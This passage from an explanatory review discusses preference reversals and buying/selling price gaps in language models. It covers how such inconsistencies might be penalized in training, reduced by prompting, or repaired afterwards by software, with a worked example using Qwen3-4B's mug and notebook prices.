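A more serious gap for preference reversals is that each penalty covers only one kind of answer, whether probabilities, purchases or investments. A model could score zero on all of them and still choose the P-bet while putting a higher price on the $-bet. To train out these reversals, a developer would have to penalize disagreement between formats. Ford and colleagues calculated the misfit between a model's answers and the single set of dollar values that fits them best. That misfit could serve as the penalty, but nobody seems to have trained a model on it.

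### Correcting the answers afterwards

Asking a model to be rational takes fewer resources than retraining it. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. This reduced their biases only modestly, and adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce them.

Software can instead repair the answers after the model gives them, as Kotawala and Paleka and colleagues did with forecasts. Andrews also cites a forecasting system by Alur and colleagues (2025), in which a supervising agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event. Chadwick and colleagues have proposed their rationality layer to do the same kind of repair on preferences.

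For the mugs and notebooks, a program could ask the model for its buying and selling prices, then buy only at the lower one and sell only at the higher. Qwen3-4B's average prices would then be $5.17 for buying and $7.89 for selling, so a trader could not profit from the difference.
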